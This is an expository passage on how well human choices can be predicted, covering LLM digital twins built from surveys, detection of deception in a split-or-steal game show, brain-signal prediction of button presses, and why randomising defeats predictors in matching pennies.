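Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) relied on surveys alone for *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers tested the twins on 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biased judgement, plus a set of decisions about whether to buy 40 products at given prices. The participants repeated these tasks later and matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%. The twins reached 71.7%, or about 88% of that figure, as Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

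### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Peng and colleagues then invited the same participants to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share an article. They compared twins that had the full 500-question record with simpler twins. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale, and calculated the correlation across people separately for each question.

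| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic items | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the full record were about as accurate as twins given 14 demographic items, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The full record did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

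So the same twins score well in one study and badly in the other, mainly because most people give similar answers to most questions. Suppose 100 people rate something from 1 to 7, and 80 of them answer 5, ten answer 3 and ten answer 7. One predictor predicts 5 for everybody. Two others each predict 3 for ten people, 7 for another ten and 5 for the rest, but they differ in how many of their 20 predictions of 3 or 7 are right. When those predictions are wrong, the person always answered 5.

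| Predictor | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts 5 for everybody | 93.3% | 0 |
| Makes 20 unusual predictions, 4 of them right | 89.3% | 0.20 |
| Makes 20 unusual predictions, 16 of them right | 97.3% | 0.80 |

The second predictor is almost 90% accurate, although it identifies few of the unusual people. It is less accurate than the constant guess, which uses no personal data, because most of its predictions of an unusual choice are wrong. The third predictor identifies most of the unusual people but is only four percentage points more accurate than the constant guess.

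Published twins have the same problem. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared them with a rule that predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On the tasks in *Twin-2K-500*, it reached 93% of retest accuracy, compared with 89% for their reconstruction of the twins. Of the 77 papers they reviewed on using language models in place of people, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those six reported the rule's accuracy.

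The rule has an advantage over the twins because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which someone must first collect. A twin can answer a question that nobody has answered, so it is useful for estimating what people in general will say. However, the personal record adds little for this purpose. The language model in Peng and colleagues' studies was only 0.014 less accurate with no personal data at all.

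However, a shop choosing which customers to send an offer to needs a predictor with a high correlation, and a high accuracy score is almost useless for this.

### What the twins leave out

A low correlation might only mean that people's deviations from the average are random. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated tasks in *Twin-2K-500*. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then checked how much of that deviation recurred when the person answered again about four weeks later.

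| Part of a person's deviation from the average | Share of the variation |
| --- | --- |
| General tendency to answer higher or lower than others | 6.4% |
| Stable response to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The first two rows add up to 61.2%, the most any predictor could explain if the noise is truly random. The twins explained 5.3%. Most of what they missed was therefore stable, and almost all of that stable part was specific to the question. They recovered about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only a tenth of their stable responses to particular questions.

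Using the same records, a standard linear model explained 15.4% of the deviations, almost three times as much as the twins did. However, it had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to each question, which showed which of the 500 items were relevant. The language model had only general knowledge to identify them, and it did much better on some subjects than on others. It recovered 13.4 percentage points of the question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies, where a person's politics are an obvious clue, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

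The twins also stay too close to the model's default answers. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the answers of twins with the full record differed on average by 25% of the scale from those of the people they simulated, by 17% from those of the model with no personal data, and by 13% from those of the demographic twins. The twins' answers varied less from person to person than the humans' did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

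Training the model on people's answers can correct the spread of its predictions without making them more accurate. After Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the variation in its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the predictions were right for each person less often. According to Ahn and colleagues, the share of question-specific variation the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

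Training has improved accuracy in at least one case. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on interviews, surveys and other participants' answers to the test questions. The same model reached 62.2% when trained with demographics as the only personal input. Both the personal record and the training on the test questions seem to have helped.

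Social media posts can be even harder to use. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer samples didn't reliably reduce the error. When given the person's actual personality scores instead, GPT-4 could answer suitably for some traits, especially extraversion and neuroticism. For those traits at least, inferring the personality from the posts seems to be harder than answering in line with it.

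### Personal details in psychology experiments

The studies so far mostly predict answers to survey questions. Binz and colleagues instead used the Psych-201 dataset to test whether personal details help predict behaviour in psychology experiments. Before each transcript, they inserted a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. The effect on the predictions was close to zero, with a Cohen's d between −0.02 and 0.02 depending on the model. The details didn't help even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

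But the transcripts already contain the person's earlier choices in the same session. If a seven-year-old plays a game in a typically childish way, the model can learn this from the first few moves, and the age adds little. The test therefore shows only that personal details add almost nothing to a record of behaviour in the same task. They might still help predict someone's first choice. The details also have no obvious connection with many of the tasks, such as deciding whether a string of letters is an English word.

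### From one topic to another

A good model of a person should be able to use what they said about one subject to predict their view of another. *HugAgent* (2025), by Li, Mo and colleagues, tests this. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and the zoning of land for building. Language models then had to predict what each person currently believed and how they would respond to a new situation. For example, one question asked what people would think of surveillance if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after problems.

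The best system predicted people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy, while people matched their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time when asked again two weeks later. On new situations, the best model reached 68.6%, compared with 85.7% for people's own retest answers. A prediction about a new situation counted as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. The retest figures are rough because they come from only 13 people.

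The researchers also changed what they gave to one of the models, GPT-4o.

| What the prediction used | Current beliefs | New situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's interview and survey on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Someone else's interview on the same topic | – | 39.3% |
| The most common answer, no language model | 65.8% | 58.2% |

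The model predicted a person's current beliefs no better from an interview on a different topic than from a few demographic facts, and it would have done better by always giving the most common answer. An interview with the same person on the topic of the question helped a lot. The model was therefore using personal information, but mainly by matching what the person had said to a closely related question.

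New situations were also harder because the models tended to predict that people wouldn't change their minds. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's view would change only about half the time. When it detected a change, it usually got the direction right. Longer interviews didn't help with this, though they seemed to slightly improve predictions of current beliefs.

Despite these findings, people may still have a consistent way of thinking across topics. It is also possible that a person's views on zoning and surveillance have little to do with each other, in which case no predictor could infer much about one from the other. To find out which is true, researchers would need to train a simpler model on many people's answers across topics, as Ahn and colleagues did with the linear model.

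### When a long record helps

The clearest success is *Synthetic Personalities*, in which Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has been running since 1984. They set aside 183 randomly chosen questions for testing and gave the models increasing amounts of the rest. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen 3 when it received the survey answers as a conversation and could reason before answering.

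| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 demographic items | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| Plus a quarter of the 728 other answers | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Plus half | 73.5% | 0.47 |
| Plus three quarters | 75.3% | 0.57 |
| Plus all | 76.7% | 0.59 |

The correlation is calculated across people for each question, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, but is three times as high. Another model, Gemma 4, was the most accurate, at 78.8%. In a version of Qwen 3 that answered without reasoning first, accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal data to 76.2% with the full record. That gain of about 11 points is far larger than the 1.4 points in the American studies.

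The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their test questions from the same survey as the inputs, and most concern facts such as employment, housing, income and migration. Those facts constrain each other. Someone who rents a flat won't report mortgage payments on it, and someone who has never moved country won't report arriving in Germany. Fewer than 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, wrote new studies on subjects that the original 500 questions often didn't cover.

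The number of inputs mattered more than how the researchers chose them. Questions picked at random worked just as well as those with the most varied answers, which the researchers had favored on the theory that a question almost everyone answers "yes" to does little to distinguish one person from another. They didn't test picking the questions most relevant to each prediction, which the other studies suggest would work better.

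Park and colleagues also found that a rich record can make a twin resemble its human more than it resembles the model's default. Twins given only demographics agreed with a model that had no personal data 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Peng and colleagues found the opposite for their twins, which used the older GPT-4.1. The newer model may be part of the reason. Another may be that the General Social Survey asks about things people discuss in an interview about their lives.

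### Choices with money at stake

Park and colleagues tested predictions of real choices as well as opinions. Their participants played five economic games for money, including the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The table shows how far the predictions were from people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the prediction used | Average error |
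| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The two-hour interview did not improve the predictions. People's own earlier choices predicted their later ones better than any twin did, so their choices were stable enough for better predictions to be possible. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money, and personal information didn't correct this. Training the smaller model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly because the model then gave nearly everyone the same answer. Its error was almost as low, at 0.25, when it was given only demographics.

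Park and colleagues suggest that researchers may learn what people value from an interview without learning how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. For example, someone who praises generosity may still keep all the money when given a sum to divide. They propose asking people how they would divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, which is much closer to the choice they are trying to predict.

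## Predicting from words, faces and brain signals

Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews didn't help predict how people would divide a sum of money. But people's words, faces and brain activity carry signals just before they choose. Although these signals leave a predictor little time to act, they concern the choice itself and not just the person's general outlook.

### Split or steal

Each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, ended with two contestants playing for a jackpot. They talked for about 20 seconds, then each secretly chose "split" or "steal".

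| | Other contestant splits | Other contestant steals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Contestant splits** | Each gets half | The other gets everything |
| **Contestant steals** | The contestant gets everything | Neither gets anything |

A contestant who steals never wins less than they would by splitting, and wins twice as much if the other contestant splits. Contestants therefore have an incentive to promise to split and then steal. Nearly all contestants said they would split, but 46% of them stole, so a predictor that always guesses "split" is right 54% of the time.

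Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, trained an algorithm on videos of 302 contestants and tested it on 128 others. Software measured where each contestant looked, their eyebrow movements and other facial expressions, including signs of emotions such as happiness and anger. The algorithm also used the pitch and loudness of the voice, the number of words, how positive the words were, whether the contestant had promised to split, the contestant's age and the size of the jackpot, which averaged £13,444.

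The algorithm correctly predicted the choices of 84 of the 128 test contestants (65.6%). If the test contestants stole as often as the others, this is about a quarter of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy. With so few test cases, the algorithm's true accuracy could plausibly be between 57% and 74%.

People who watched the same kind of video were right 54.1% of the time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe this as slightly better than chance, but always guessing "split" would have done about as well. Viewers who learned the right answer after each guess did no better, with an accuracy of 51.8%.

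The viewers did pick up a little information. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the probability that a predictor gave a randomly chosen contestant who stole a higher chance of stealing than a randomly chosen contestant who split. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking. The algorithm scored 0.71 and the viewers 0.54. Viewers who watched without sound scored 0.49, so the others probably noticed something in the words or voices.

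Contestants who made an explicit, unconditional promise to split were 43% less likely to steal than those who didn't. Older contestants also stole less often, while those who used more positive language or played for larger jackpots stole more often. Age and jackpot size were known before the conversation began, so some of the algorithm's success came from these facts rather than from anything the contestants said or showed. The contestants were trying to convince each other and had no reason to worry about an algorithm.

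### Promises that leave a way out

Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, looked more closely at what contestants on a show of this kind said. They sorted statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. These examples are invented:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
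| **Implicit** | "Nobody should go home with nothing." | "If we trust each other, we'll both be happy." |

They propose that people who plan to steal but dislike lying will prefer statements they can defend afterwards. Someone who says "I will split if you do" and then steals can claim to have expected the other person to steal, an excuse that isn't available after saying "I will split." Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were indeed less likely to split.

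This explains how promises can be informative even though anyone can make them. If nobody minded lying, everyone who planned to steal would make the firmest promise available, and promises would not help predict choices. Promises are therefore informative only for people who are uncomfortable with an outright lie, and a predictor that relies on them will be wrong about a contestant who lies easily.

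### Advice before and after the video

In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested whether viewers would use the algorithm's predictions. The 597 participants each watched 20 videos. For two groups of viewers, the researchers flagged two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. One group saw each flag before the video and the other saw it afterwards. Three out of four flags were correct, but the researchers didn't tell the viewers this.

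The table shows the average chance of stealing that viewers gave for the flagged contestants, and how often they were right about them.

| Group | Flagged as likely to split | Flagged as likely to steal | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flags shown | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Flag after the video | 36% | 53% | 55% |
| Flag before the video | 27% | 65% | 64% |

The same advice had a much larger effect when it came first. Some of the difference in correct guesses is probably luck, because the group that saw flags first was already about 3 points more accurate before it saw any flags. But even this group would have done better by following every flag, which would have given it 75% accuracy.

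Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think people judge a video in light of whatever they learned first. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said they relied on them at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. Both groups thought the flags were right about 60% of the time. The second group thought they were about as accurate as the flags, so they saw little reason to change their minds.

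In the published version of the paper, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) list thirteen earlier studies of advice from algorithms. The advice affected decisions in all nine studies where people received it before forming a judgement, and in none of the four where they received it afterwards. Those studies covered decisions as different as reading medical scans and sentencing criminals, so the experiment is better evidence that timing itself matters.

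### Brain scans before a button press

A brain recording might reveal a choice before the person says or does anything. The best-known attempt at this is *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Subjects lay in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and watched a letter that changed every half second. Whenever they felt like it, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By their reports, 89% of the decisions came within the last second before the press.

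The researchers trained a classifier to predict left or right presses from the activity in one small brain region at one time before the decision. They tested it on data it hadn't trained on, then repeated the process for other regions and times. Signals from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice 7 seconds before people said they had made it. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so the activity itself may have come up to 10 seconds before. The average activity in this region didn't rise beforehand, and only its fine spatial pattern differed between left and right.

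The accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment on eleven people with a stronger scanner and reached an accuracy of up to 57%. Predictions were better than chance from about 7.5 seconds before the decision. This supports the original result, but two of the researchers worked on both studies, and the predictive region was on the opposite side of the brain from the one in the original study. A review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013), puts the accuracy of such predictions at 55–60%.

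These figures measure the classifier's accuracy on combined data from each run of the experiment, not on single presses, as *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013) explains. In Bode and colleagues' study, a run lasted five minutes and contained about eleven presses. The classifier received one pattern summarising the run's left presses and another summarising its right presses. Combining five or six presses into each pattern removes a lot of noise. If the noise in each press is independent, 57% accuracy on these patterns corresponds to only about 53% on a single press.

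Bode and colleagues also took their 57% from the location in the frontopolar cortex that gave the best predictions. The best of many noisy results usually overstates the true accuracy slightly, so the real figure may be lower still.

### The previous press as a rival predictor

A person's earlier button presses may predict the next one as well as a brain scan does. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated Soon and colleagues' task with 20 students and no scanner. A classifier given only the previous press was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 students who used both buttons about equally often, as the original study had required of its participants.

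That condition may have affected the accuracy. Soon and colleagues had excluded 24 of 36 candidates for favouring one button. When Lages and Jaworska included all but one of their own students, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which could have been chance. Selecting people who use both buttons equally may favour people who tend to alternate, and the classifier relied on alternation.

Allefeld and colleagues also found the habit in Soon and colleagues' own data, where the previous press predicted the next one 64% of the time and 11 of the 12 subjects switched buttons more often than they repeated. This figure is for single presses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% from brain scans. But single presses are harder to predict, which makes the brain scans' accuracy less impressive.

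The habit could also explain the brain result. Suppose someone switches buttons 65% of the time, and part of their brain retains a trace of the last press. A classifier that reads this trace perfectly can predict the next press 65% of the time, even if the brain hasn't started to prepare it. Selecting equal numbers of left and right presses for the analysis doesn't remove the problem, because the press before each one still helps predict it.

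Bode and colleagues argue against this explanation. Their subjects waited about 30 seconds between presses on average, long enough for the signal from the last press to fade. A leftover signal should also be strongest at the start of the wait, but the researchers found predictive information only as the next decision approached.

Lages and Jaworska reply that people chose when to press and that some waits were much shorter than average. When researchers line up the recordings by the next press, traces of the previous press fall in the few seconds before it if the wait was short. They also suggest that the classifier may have detected an intention to switch or stay. Such an intention would fit the timing better than a leftover trace, since people may think of their last press only when they are about to make another.

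The 60% and 57% accuracies are for scans alone, so they don't show whether a scan adds anything to the record of earlier presses, which is what matters for prediction. Lages and Jaworska propose analysing equal numbers of all four pairs of presses (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right). The previous press would then give no clue to the next, and any remaining accuracy would have to come from something else in the scan.

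### Electrodes during matching pennies

In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (2012), Maoz, Ye and colleagues predicted choices during a game of matching pennies. Their subjects were epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in or on their brains for medical reasons. In each round, the patient watched a five-second countdown, then had to raise one hand immediately. The patient won ten cents from the opponent if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same hand.

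With two of the patients, a computer analysed the signals during the game. Half a second before the countdown ended, it played a tone in one of the experimenter's ears to indicate which hand to raise. Its predictions were right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for the other, for whom the researchers used settings based on earlier patients. At the average accuracy of 68%, a patient loses an average of 3.6 cents per round, or $1.80 over a 50-round game.

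The live system could use only ten electrodes. When the researchers later ran a more powerful version on recordings from seven patients, it was right about 65% of the time more than four seconds before the countdown ended and 83% of the time just before it ended. The researchers chose some settings, such as the range of frequencies, because they gave the best predictions. This can make results from existing recordings look too good, so the live result is firmer evidence.

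The computer received no record of the patient's earlier choices, but the brain signals might have contained traces of them. Habit could plausibly explain the early 65%, which is close to the accuracy of predicting Soon and colleagues' subjects from their previous press. It is less likely to explain the 83%, because a signal that carries only a person's history can't predict better than the history itself, and predictions from the previous press were only 75% accurate for even the most predictable of those subjects.

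### Accuracy and lead time

The table puts the brain results in order of time. Guessing would be right about half the time in each case.

| Time relative to the choice | Input | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 7 seconds before | Scan of frontopolar cortex, Soon and colleagues | About 60%, combined presses |
| More than 4 seconds before | Electrodes, analysed later | About 65% |
| 1.5 seconds before | Scan of frontopolar cortex, Bode and colleagues | 57%, combined presses |
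| 0.5 seconds before | Electrodes, live | 68% |
| Just before | Electrodes, analysed later | 83% |
| 4–6 seconds after | Scan of motor cortex, Soon and colleagues | Up to 75%, combined presses |

Times are measured from the end of the countdown for the electrodes and from the reported decision for the scans. In the electrode recordings, accuracy rises as the choice approaches. It also depends on the type of recording, since electrodes were more accurate four seconds ahead than a scan was 1.5 seconds ahead. Even after the press, when the choice was settled, the motor cortex scan identified it correctly at most 75% of the time. Much of the error in the earlier scans may therefore come from the measurement rather than from the person being undecided.

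The rise from 65% to 83% could have two explanations. Patients might lean gradually towards one hand in every round. Or they might decide at different moments, with the computer's predictions always right after they decide and right half the time before. In that case, they would have decided in 30% of rounds by the earlier time (30% plus half of the other 70% is 65%) and in 66% of rounds by the later time.

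Maoz and colleagues also let the computer skip the 30% of rounds in which it was least confident, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Skipping wouldn't help if every round were equally hard to predict, so the rounds must have differed in how predictable they were, though some may just have had noisier recordings. If 66% of rounds were certain and the computer could identify them perfectly, skipping would have raised its accuracy to 97%.

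### When prediction becomes observation

*Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot* (Schneier, 2019) describes a 2013 robot from the University of Tokyo that wins the game every time. It watches the player's hand, works out which shape the fingers are forming and quickly makes the winning move. The two moves look simultaneous to a person, but the robot starts after the player's hand has begun to reveal the choice, so it doesn't need to predict the choice before the hand moves.

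The robot wins every time because it has an input that other rock-paper-scissors programs lack, and that input almost determines the answer. Its perfect record therefore doesn't show that people's choices can be predicted before they make them. The brain recordings are harder to classify. A patient in Maoz and colleagues' game may have chosen a hand two seconds before the countdown ended, and if so, the computer detected a decision the patient had already made. Similarly, a contestant on *Golden Balls* may have decided to steal before the conversation began.

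In a game, this distinction matters less than whether the opponent gets the information in time to use it. A player who rolls a die to choose each throw can't be predicted from past throws, but would still lose every round to the robot, because the throw is decided before the hand moves.

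## Subjects who randomise

A robot that can watch a person's hand move has a much easier task than a predictor that must guess how a die will land. Choosing at random is the only defence that works against every predictor that must guess in advance, but it has a drawback, and people find it hard to do without a coin or a die.

### What a coin flip guarantees

Suppose a subject in matching pennies flips a fair coin and plays whatever comes up. The predictor guesses heads with some probability g, which may depend on anything it has learned so far. The coin lands heads half the time whatever the guess, so the probability that the guess is right is

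g × ½ + (1 − g) × ½ = ½

This holds for every g, so a predictor with a brain scan and ten years of records does no better than one with no inputs. The proof assumes that the coin is fair, that the guess is independent of how it lands, and that the subject always follows the result. A subject who rejects a fourth head in a row because it would look wrong creates a pattern that the predictor can use.

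A *deterministic* predictor always makes the same guess from the same inputs. A subject who has the program and its inputs can therefore make it wrong every time by running it first and choosing the other option.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever side the subject has played more often, and guesses heads when the two are level. It will be wrong in every round if the subject alternates, starting with tails. In the first round the predictor guesses heads and the subject plays tails. Tails is now ahead, so the predictor guesses tails and the subject plays heads. The sides are then level again, and the pattern repeats. Guessing heads every time would have been right in half of the rounds.

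A more complicated prediction program doesn't help if the subject can run it too. Few people can run a neural network in their heads, though, which is why the players in earlier experiments could beat the simplest bots but not the more complex ones.

### Mixed equilibrium

In game theory, a *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities for choosing each option, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the subject plays heads with probability p and the predictor guesses heads with probability g, the subject's average result in matching pennies is

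−(2p − 1)(2g − 1)

If p is one half, the predictor wins nothing on average, whatever it guesses. Otherwise, it can always guess the more common side and win an average of |2p − 1| pennies per round. The subject can likewise exploit a predictor that favours one side, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose evenly at random.

The best mixture is uneven when the options have different payoffs. A penalty kick in football is a version of matching pennies in which the goalkeeper is the predictor. These invented figures give a kicker's chance of scoring:

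| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Kicker shoots left** | 60% | 90% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 90% | 70% |

This kicker shoots better to the right. If the kicker shoots left with probability p, the chance of scoring is 0.9 − 0.3p against a goalkeeper who dives left and 0.7 + 0.2p against one who dives right. These are equal at p = 0.4, where the kicker scores 78% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the kicker shot left half the time, the chance of scoring against a goalkeeper who always dived left would be only 75%.

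A goalkeeper who always dives right will guess this kicker's direction correctly 60% of the time, but this doesn't hurt the kicker. Accuracy above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a subject has made a mistake. The subject needs to prevent the predictor from gaining an advantage by guessing. This is the same as holding the predictor's accuracy to 50% only if a correct guess hurts the subject equally whichever option the subject chose.

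In a 2002 study of real penalty kicks by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose, which the philosopher Thomas Icard cites in *Why Be Random?* (2019), both kickers and goalkeepers appeared to use mixed strategies. But a mixture of directions is only weak evidence that a player is randomising, because a player can use both sides in the right proportions and still follow a pattern.

Short records also make it hard to tell how well an individual randomises. Suppose a kicker should shoot left and right equally often but shoots right 60% of the time. After 30 kicks, a standard statistical test would detect the bias less than one time in five. A goalkeeper who has only those 30 kicks to learn from would also struggle to detect it, which helps the kicker.

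### Why predictors randomise too

A subject can defeat any deterministic predictor, so a predictor must also randomise to guarantee any level of accuracy. Guessing at random guarantees 50% accuracy, but does no better against someone who always plays heads. Mathematicians have found predictors with small regret, meaning that they do nearly as well as the best fixed rule on *every* sequence of choices.

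James Hannan published such a method in 1957. *A Conversation with James Hannan* describes a Hannan strategy as one that makes the best reply to a smoothed version of the subject's past frequencies, whereas the rule that failed above used the unsmoothed frequencies. David Blackwell's procedure, from the same decade, uses both the share of heads so far and the predictor's own error rate.

Feder, Merhav and Gutman, in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (1992), give a simpler version. If the subject has chosen one side clearly more often, their predictor guesses that side. If the counts are close, it guesses at random, favouring the more frequent side gradually more as its lead grows. The gradual change is essential because a predictor that flips a coin only at exact ties, and otherwise guesses the more frequent side, is wrong 75% of the time when the subject strictly alternates.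 The counts are then tied before every second choice, and the predictor is wrong on half of those choices and all of the others.

A proof in Rakhlin and Li's *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (2015) shows why a guarantee is possible. Suppose each possible sequence of choices has a target, which is the number of errors the predictor may make on average if that sequence occurs. Every predictor is wrong in half the rounds on average against a fair coin, so a predictor can meet all the targets only if they average at least half the number of rounds. Rakhlin and Li prove that this condition is also sufficient, provided that changing one of the subject's choices never changes the target by more than one error.

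The proof also supplies the predictor. Before each guess, it imagines that coin flips will decide the rest of the game. It works out the average target if the next choice is heads, and again if it is tails. It then guesses heads with probability

½ + ½ × (average target after tails − average target after heads)

so it leans towards the option that leaves less room for error.

Here is how this works over four rounds. The best constant guess, chosen afterwards, makes as many errors as there are choices of the less common side. Over all sixteen sequences, this averages 1.25 errors. The targets have to average 2, so we add 0.75 to each. The formula then gives these instructions:

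1. Guess at random in the first round.
2. In the second round, guess the subject's first choice with a probability of 75%.
3. In the third, guess the same side again if the first two choices matched, and guess at random if they didn't.
4. In the fourth, guess whichever side the subject has played more often.

| Subject's choices | Errors of best constant guess | Predictor's expected errors, round by round |
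| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads, heads, heads | 0 | ½ + ¼ + 0 + 0 = 0.75 |
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | 1 | ½ + ¼ + 0 + 1 = 1.75 |
| Heads, tails, tails, tails | 1 | ½ + ¾ + ½ + 0 = 1.75 |
| Heads, heads, tails, tails | 2 | ½ + ¼ + 1 + 1 = 2.75 |
| Heads, tails, heads, tails | 2 | ½ + ¾ + ½ + 1 = 2.75 |

The regret is 0.75 errors every time, which is a lot over four rounds. But it grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, to about 4 errors in 100 rounds and 40 in 10,000. No predictor can guarantee a smaller regret, because a subject who flips a coin makes every predictor wrong half the time on average. The best constant guess in hindsight is wrong slightly less often, since one side usually comes up more by luck.

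A subject who knows this program and plans every move around it still can't push the program's expected errors above the limit. To do that, the subject would need to know the results of the predictor's coin flips in advance.

A predictor can have low regret and still be inaccurate, however. One that does nearly as well as the best constant guess will be right only about half the time against someone who alternates. Feder and colleagues address this by keeping a separate count for each situation, such as "the last choice was heads", much as SEER did. The predictor then does nearly as well as the best rule that uses those situations, and it learns to predict alternation almost perfectly. But the limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of situations, so it is nearly three times as high for eight situations as for one.

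Feder and colleagues prove that a predictor whose memory lengthens slowly enough will eventually match any rule with a finite memory. But if memory lengthens so fast that the number of situations grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no predictor can match the best rule on every sequence, according to *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences*. The predictor would meet each situation only a few times. The same problem hurt the long-memory models in rock-paper-scissors.

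### What randomising costs

In matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good, so flipping a coin costs nothing. Usually one option is better. Suppose A is worth 3 to the subject, B is worth 2, and a correct prediction costs the subject L. The subject chooses A with probability p. The predictor knows p and guesses the more likely option, so it is right with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The subject's average result is

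3p + 2(1 − p) − L × max(p, 1 − p)

Choosing B more often than A never makes sense, because A is worth more and the predictor would be just as accurate. If p is at least one half, the expression simplifies to

2 + (1 − L)p

When L is less than 1, this rises with p, so the subject should always choose A. When L is more than 1, it falls with p, so the subject should set p to one half, the lowest value in this range.

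| Cost of being predicted | Always A | A 75% of the time | A 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| L = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| L = 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Partial randomising is never the best choice here, except at L = 1, where it ties with other choices. The threshold is 1 because A and B differ in value by 1. A shopper who values one product £10 more than another shouldn't buy the worse one half the time to avoid a £3 markup.

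The calculation assumes that the predictor already has the subject's probabilities. If the predictor has no information and guesses each option equally often, the subject loses L/2 on average whatever they do, so they may as well take A every time. A subject who expects only a few rounds may do best to ignore the predictor, because it won't have time to learn. Randomising becomes worthwhile once the predictor has enough data to exploit a habit, or if it already has data on many similar people.

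### When leaving a choice to chance is rational

Many decision theorists doubt that randomising is ever better than a definite choice. Suppose L is 3 and the subject thinks there is a 60% chance that the predictor will guess A. Then A is worth 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and B is worth 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.8. A coin flip between them is worth 1.0, the average of the two. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the subject should choose A. The same argument applies to any other belief about the predictor, and Icard calls it the Bayesian argument against randomisation.

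The Bayesian argument is consistent with the previous calculation because it holds the predictor's guess fixed, whereas in that calculation the subject could change the guess by changing p. Icard agrees that randomising obviously helps against an opponent who will learn your probabilities before moving, but asks whether it can help without such an opponent.

He gives two reasons why it can. The first is that people sometimes run out of time to think, and randomising may be the best plan they have found by then. A penalty kicker trying to outguess the goalkeeper may think "I went right last time, so the goalkeeper expects right, so I should go left, but the goalkeeper will have thought of that". The kicker might find a reason to prefer one side with more time, but has to kick now, and a coin flip at least guarantees an even chance of sending the ball the opposite way to the goalkeeper.

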